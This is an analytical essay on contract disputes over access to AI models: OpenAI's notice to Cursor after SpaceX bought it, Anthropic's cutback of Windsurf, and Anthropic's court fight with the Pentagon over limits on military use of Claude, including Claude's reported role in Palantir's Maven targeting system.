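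Shah and Kalia reported in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that Musk replied that he "couldn't care less" and called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor who had become an executive at SpaceX, was more conciliatory and said the company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the issue. According to Beam AI, he also said that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure" and that OpenAI's models served about 5 per cent of Cursor's user traffic.

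OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of cutting it off on 12 November. On 2 December it announced a new agreement, in the same week that SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. According to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the agreement has stronger protections on how OpenAI's models and their outputs may be used. OpenAI also said it had improved its own safeguards. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

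### What the change-of-control clause did

A change-of-control clause lets one party end a contract if someone else takes over the other party. Cursor's contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a takeover of Cursor, without having to allege that Cursor had done anything wrong.

Most penalties work only if the provider detects a breach, but nobody could have hidden a $60 billion takeover. The clause would be less useful against a small firm whose new owner hides behind a holding company, as MiniMax did with its resale service.

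The clause also compensates for a weakness of relational norms. Surveys associate shared norms with less opportunism, but those norms develop between particular people, and a takeover can change who those people take orders from. OpenAI praised Cursor's team in the notice announcing the cutoff but objected to the company's new owner.

Because the right to cancel soon expired, OpenAI had to decide before it could see how SpaceX would run Cursor. A hypothetical example shows how a provider might later reverse such a decision. Suppose a partner's business earns the provider 10 a year, a serious breach by the new owner would cost the provider 100, and the provider estimates a one-in-five chance of a breach each year. The expected loss is 20, so the provider should cancel. If a new contract and better technical controls cut the chance to one in twenty, the expected loss falls to 5 and the provider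 should stay. OpenAI may have reasoned this way, since it credited the December agreement partly to the two companies' joint technical progress. A higher price could also have changed its mind.

In this case the clause took effect months after the risk arose. Cursor was already training models with SpaceX in April, when it was still independent, and a company that builds a model can benefit from a rival model's answers regardless of who owns the company. A provider worried about copying would be better protected by a clause that also covers joint training with a competitor.

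A rival can also take control of a firm's people and technology without buying the firm. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* describes several deals in which a large company hires a start-up's leaders and pays to license its technology, partly to avoid possible regulatory delays. Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection, and Amazon did the same with Adept. A contract clause that mentions only a change of ownership might not apply to these deals.

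### What OpenAI could see, and what the cutoff would have changed

Unless Cursor had an exemption from logging, OpenAI could see the editor's requests and its own answers, but not what happened to the answers afterwards. The companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude were detectable because they sent thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts. The owner of a popular coding tool could copy a model without sending such prompts, by saving the answers that programmers requested for their own work. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of doing this, but OpenAI's logs would look the same whether or not Cursor had.

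The cutoff would not have closed this gap completely. Constantin notes that programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor through their own API keys, at standard prices. OpenAI would then have had a direct contract with each programmer and could have banned abusers individually, but the answers would still have appeared in software that SpaceX owned. If OpenAI was worried about what SpaceX might do with those answers, a contract that restricts their use protects it better than a cutoff that leaves this route open.

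The threat of a cutoff may not have been very strong either. Suppose a coding tool earns 100 a year, 5 of it from users of one provider's models, and four in five of those users would accept another model in the same tool. Losing the provider would cost the tool 1 a year, which is worth 9 in total if δ in the compliance condition is 0.9. The answers could easily be worth more than that to an owner training a rival model.

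Truell's 5 per cent figure comes from one side of a negotiation, and he had good reason to make the loss sound small. It also measures traffic, not revenue, and some customers may choose an editor because it offers every leading model. But The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) also describes OpenAI's leverage as weak, because Cursor now belonged to a company with its own advanced models.

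OpenAI withheld Astra immediately but kept its existing models available for another two and a half months. The penalty of losing Astra would grow over time, since programmers would notice its absence more as it improved on the old models. A provider can use the same approach against other partners that it doesn't want to cut off overnight.

OpenAI gave notice despite four years of cooperation, but that history probably affected how it handled the notice. It gave the longest notice it could, offered to help affected developers, and extended the deadline while engineers from both companies worked on a solution. This fits Lumineau and Henderson's finding that firms with a cooperative past negotiate more cooperatively once a dispute begins. However, this is one case, and OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep developers on good terms.

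Those developers had no say in any of this, and the notice period came from a contract they had never seen. Since September 2025, EU rules have let cloud customers switch provider on two months' notice, but The Next Web points out that the rules do not protect customers whose supplier withdraws. Nobody has ruled on whether API access to a model counts as a cloud service.

### Windsurf and a takeover that never happened

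In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's direct access to two Claude models after press reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for $3 billion. The American Bazaar noted that Windsurf had also not received direct access to the Claude 4 models at launch, while the coding tools Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Devin appeared to have it.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that reports of an OpenAI takeover of Windsurf were the main reason Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes him as finding it "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned a shortage of computing power and said that Anthropic wanted lasting partnerships.

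According to *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said his company had wanted to pay for full capacity and Anthropic had refused. Windsurf soon found other suppliers for the older Claude models, but not for Claude 4. Its users could access Claude Sonnet 4 with their own API keys, as Cursor's users could have done with OpenAI's models a year later.

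Anthropic did not accuse Windsurf of breaking any rule, so neither misuse nor its detection played a part in the decision. Anthropic also did not wait for a takeover. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) pointed out that Windsurf was still independent as far as was publicly known. OpenAI's bid then failed. Google hired Windsurf's leaders and licensed its technology, and Cognition, the maker of Devin, took over the rest of the company.

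Anthropic had therefore cut back a customer's access because of a takeover that never happened. OpenAI treated Cursor more fairly in this respect, because it waited until the purchase had closed and then followed a procedure Cursor had agreed to in its contract. Such a clause can protect both sides if it specifies which event lets the provider leave and how much notice the provider must give.

Windsurf relied on goodwill and ended up in the same position as the Taco Bell franchisees. It had built a product around Anthropic's models, and Anthropic had launched a competing tool, Claude Code, in February 2025.

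Windsurf could keep using Anthropic's older models only because other companies also sold access to them. The ones it turned to were presumably cloud platforms or their customers. A provider that wants a ban to cover every route has to ask those sellers to apply it too.

### The Pentagon and the limits on Claude

In Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, the usual roles were reversed and the customer tried to punish the provider. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance within the United States or for autonomous weapons. According to *Judge Blocks Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic Over AI Use* (Mills, 2026), the Pentagon argued that this refusal created unacceptable uncertainty for its operations. A commander who relies on a model does have reason to worry if the supplier can object to a use halfway through an operation.

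In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. Within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued in March, calling the designation retaliation for its refusal to allow unrestricted military use.

The government's measures went well beyond the contract in dispute. It also told federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors that they could not do unrelated business with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). Suppose a provider earns 2 units a year from a military contract and 20 from contractors who use its models for accounting and other ordinary work. If the only risk is that the military will buy elsewhere, the provider loses 2 by keeping its limits. If the government can also drive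 away the contractors, the provider loses 22, and many companies would give in.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic and permanently blocked the Pentagon's measures against the company, though the Pentagon may still stop using Claude and choose another supplier. Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, reports her finding that the government wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, and had no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* describes the criticism as a response to the government's position in contract negotiations.

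Huamani reported that the government would probably fight the ruling. A separate, narrower case that Anthropic had filed in the federal appeals court in Washington was still pending at the end of August.

The court ruled on the government's powers, not on whether Anthropic's limits were wise or whether the military should have accepted them. Under the ruling, a provider can write restrictions that a powerful customer dislikes and lose no more than the sale. But the restrictions do little for the people they protect if the customer can buy the same capability from another provider. The Pentagon had another supplier within hours.

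### Claude behind Palantir

The military also used Claude through Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments. Palantir's targeting system, Maven, reportedly used Claude in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. If so, the armed forces were relying on a model from a company that their government had just called a security risk. That fits the judge's finding better than the government's argument, although no military could replace such a system in a few days.

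Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir has said there is no evidence its software was at fault.

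In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). He said this more than three months into a closely watched use of AI in war, and added that a human makes the final decision. A provider that doesn't know whether its model was used in a strike can hardly check whether the strike complied with the provider's rules.

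The claim about human decisions is as hard to verify as a hospital's promise that its doctors review the model's advice. More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours averages at least one every 86 seconds, but many officers can work at once, so the rate doesn't show that nobody checked the targets. Anthropic would need the military's own records to learn how long each person spent reviewing a target and what they could have changed.

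Better monitoring might not have prevented the deaths in Minab. If the cause was old intelligence and a person approved the strike, the strike would not have broken either of the two limits Anthropic fought for, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The contract settled which uses Anthropic would refuse, but it could not ensure that the permitted uses were careful. That care depended on the armed forces and on Palantir, which was closer to the targeting decisions than Anthropic and knew the system far better.

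Neither side trusted the other much. Anthropic did not want to rely on the government's own judgement about surveillance and weapons, and the government treated Anthropic's refusal as a sign that the company might interfere with operations. Wathne and Heide took from Macneil the norm that a stronger partner won't use all its power, but a court, rather than this norm, restrained the government.

### Commercial rivalry and fear of misuse

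In both disputes over coding tools, the provider's stated reason and its commercial interest favored the same action. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) interprets OpenAI's notice as a competitive move that strengthened Codex, its own coding tool. The table also includes Anthropic's treatment of Cursor for comparison, because the tool and its new owner are the same as in the OpenAI dispute.

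| Provider and tool | New owner | What the provider did | Reason it gave | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Windsurf, 2025 | OpenAI, by press reports | Reduced access | Lasting partnerships, scarce computing power | Windsurf competed with Claude Code and might soon belong to a rival |
| OpenAI and Cursor, 2026 | SpaceX | Gave notice, then signed a new agreement | Past breaches by Musk's companies | Cursor competed with Codex and belonged to a rival |
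| Anthropic and Cursor, 2026 | SpaceX | Promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor | Support for Claude's users there | Sales through Cursor, and computing power rented from SpaceX |

Anthropic made its promise within hours of OpenAI's notice, according to Shah and Kalia. It was willing to supply a tool that a rival already owned, although it had refused to supply one that another rival might soon acquire. Its business with SpaceX may explain the difference. *Elon Musk's SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal* (Curry, 2026) lists Anthropic among the AI companies that lease data-centre capacity from SpaceX. The breaches that OpenAI complained of also involved OpenAI's contracts, so Anthropic had less direct reason to distrust the new owner.

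A provider that fears misuse should accept good safeguards, while one that wants to weaken a rival should refuse whatever the rival offers, so a provider's response to offers can help separate the two motives. OpenAI dropped its plan to cut off Cursor after obtaining stronger protections, which is some evidence that its stated concern was real. Anthropic turned down Windsurf's offer to pay for full capacity, but a shortage of computing power could explain that just as well as rivalry. Neither case is conclusive, because outsiders don't know what else the companies offered each other in private.

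Commercial and safety motives overlap. OpenAI's ban on copying, for example, protects both its sales and its safeguards, and a provider can sincerely care about both. But nobody in the disputes over Cursor and Windsurf complained about harm to people outside the contract.

The Pentagon case comes closest to a provider enforcing a limit against its commercial interest. Limits on surveillance protect people who are not Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic risked a large part of its government business by refusing. Its stand may have attracted some customers and employees, but Anthropic could hardly have counted on that in February, when the government was telling its contractors to stay away from the company.
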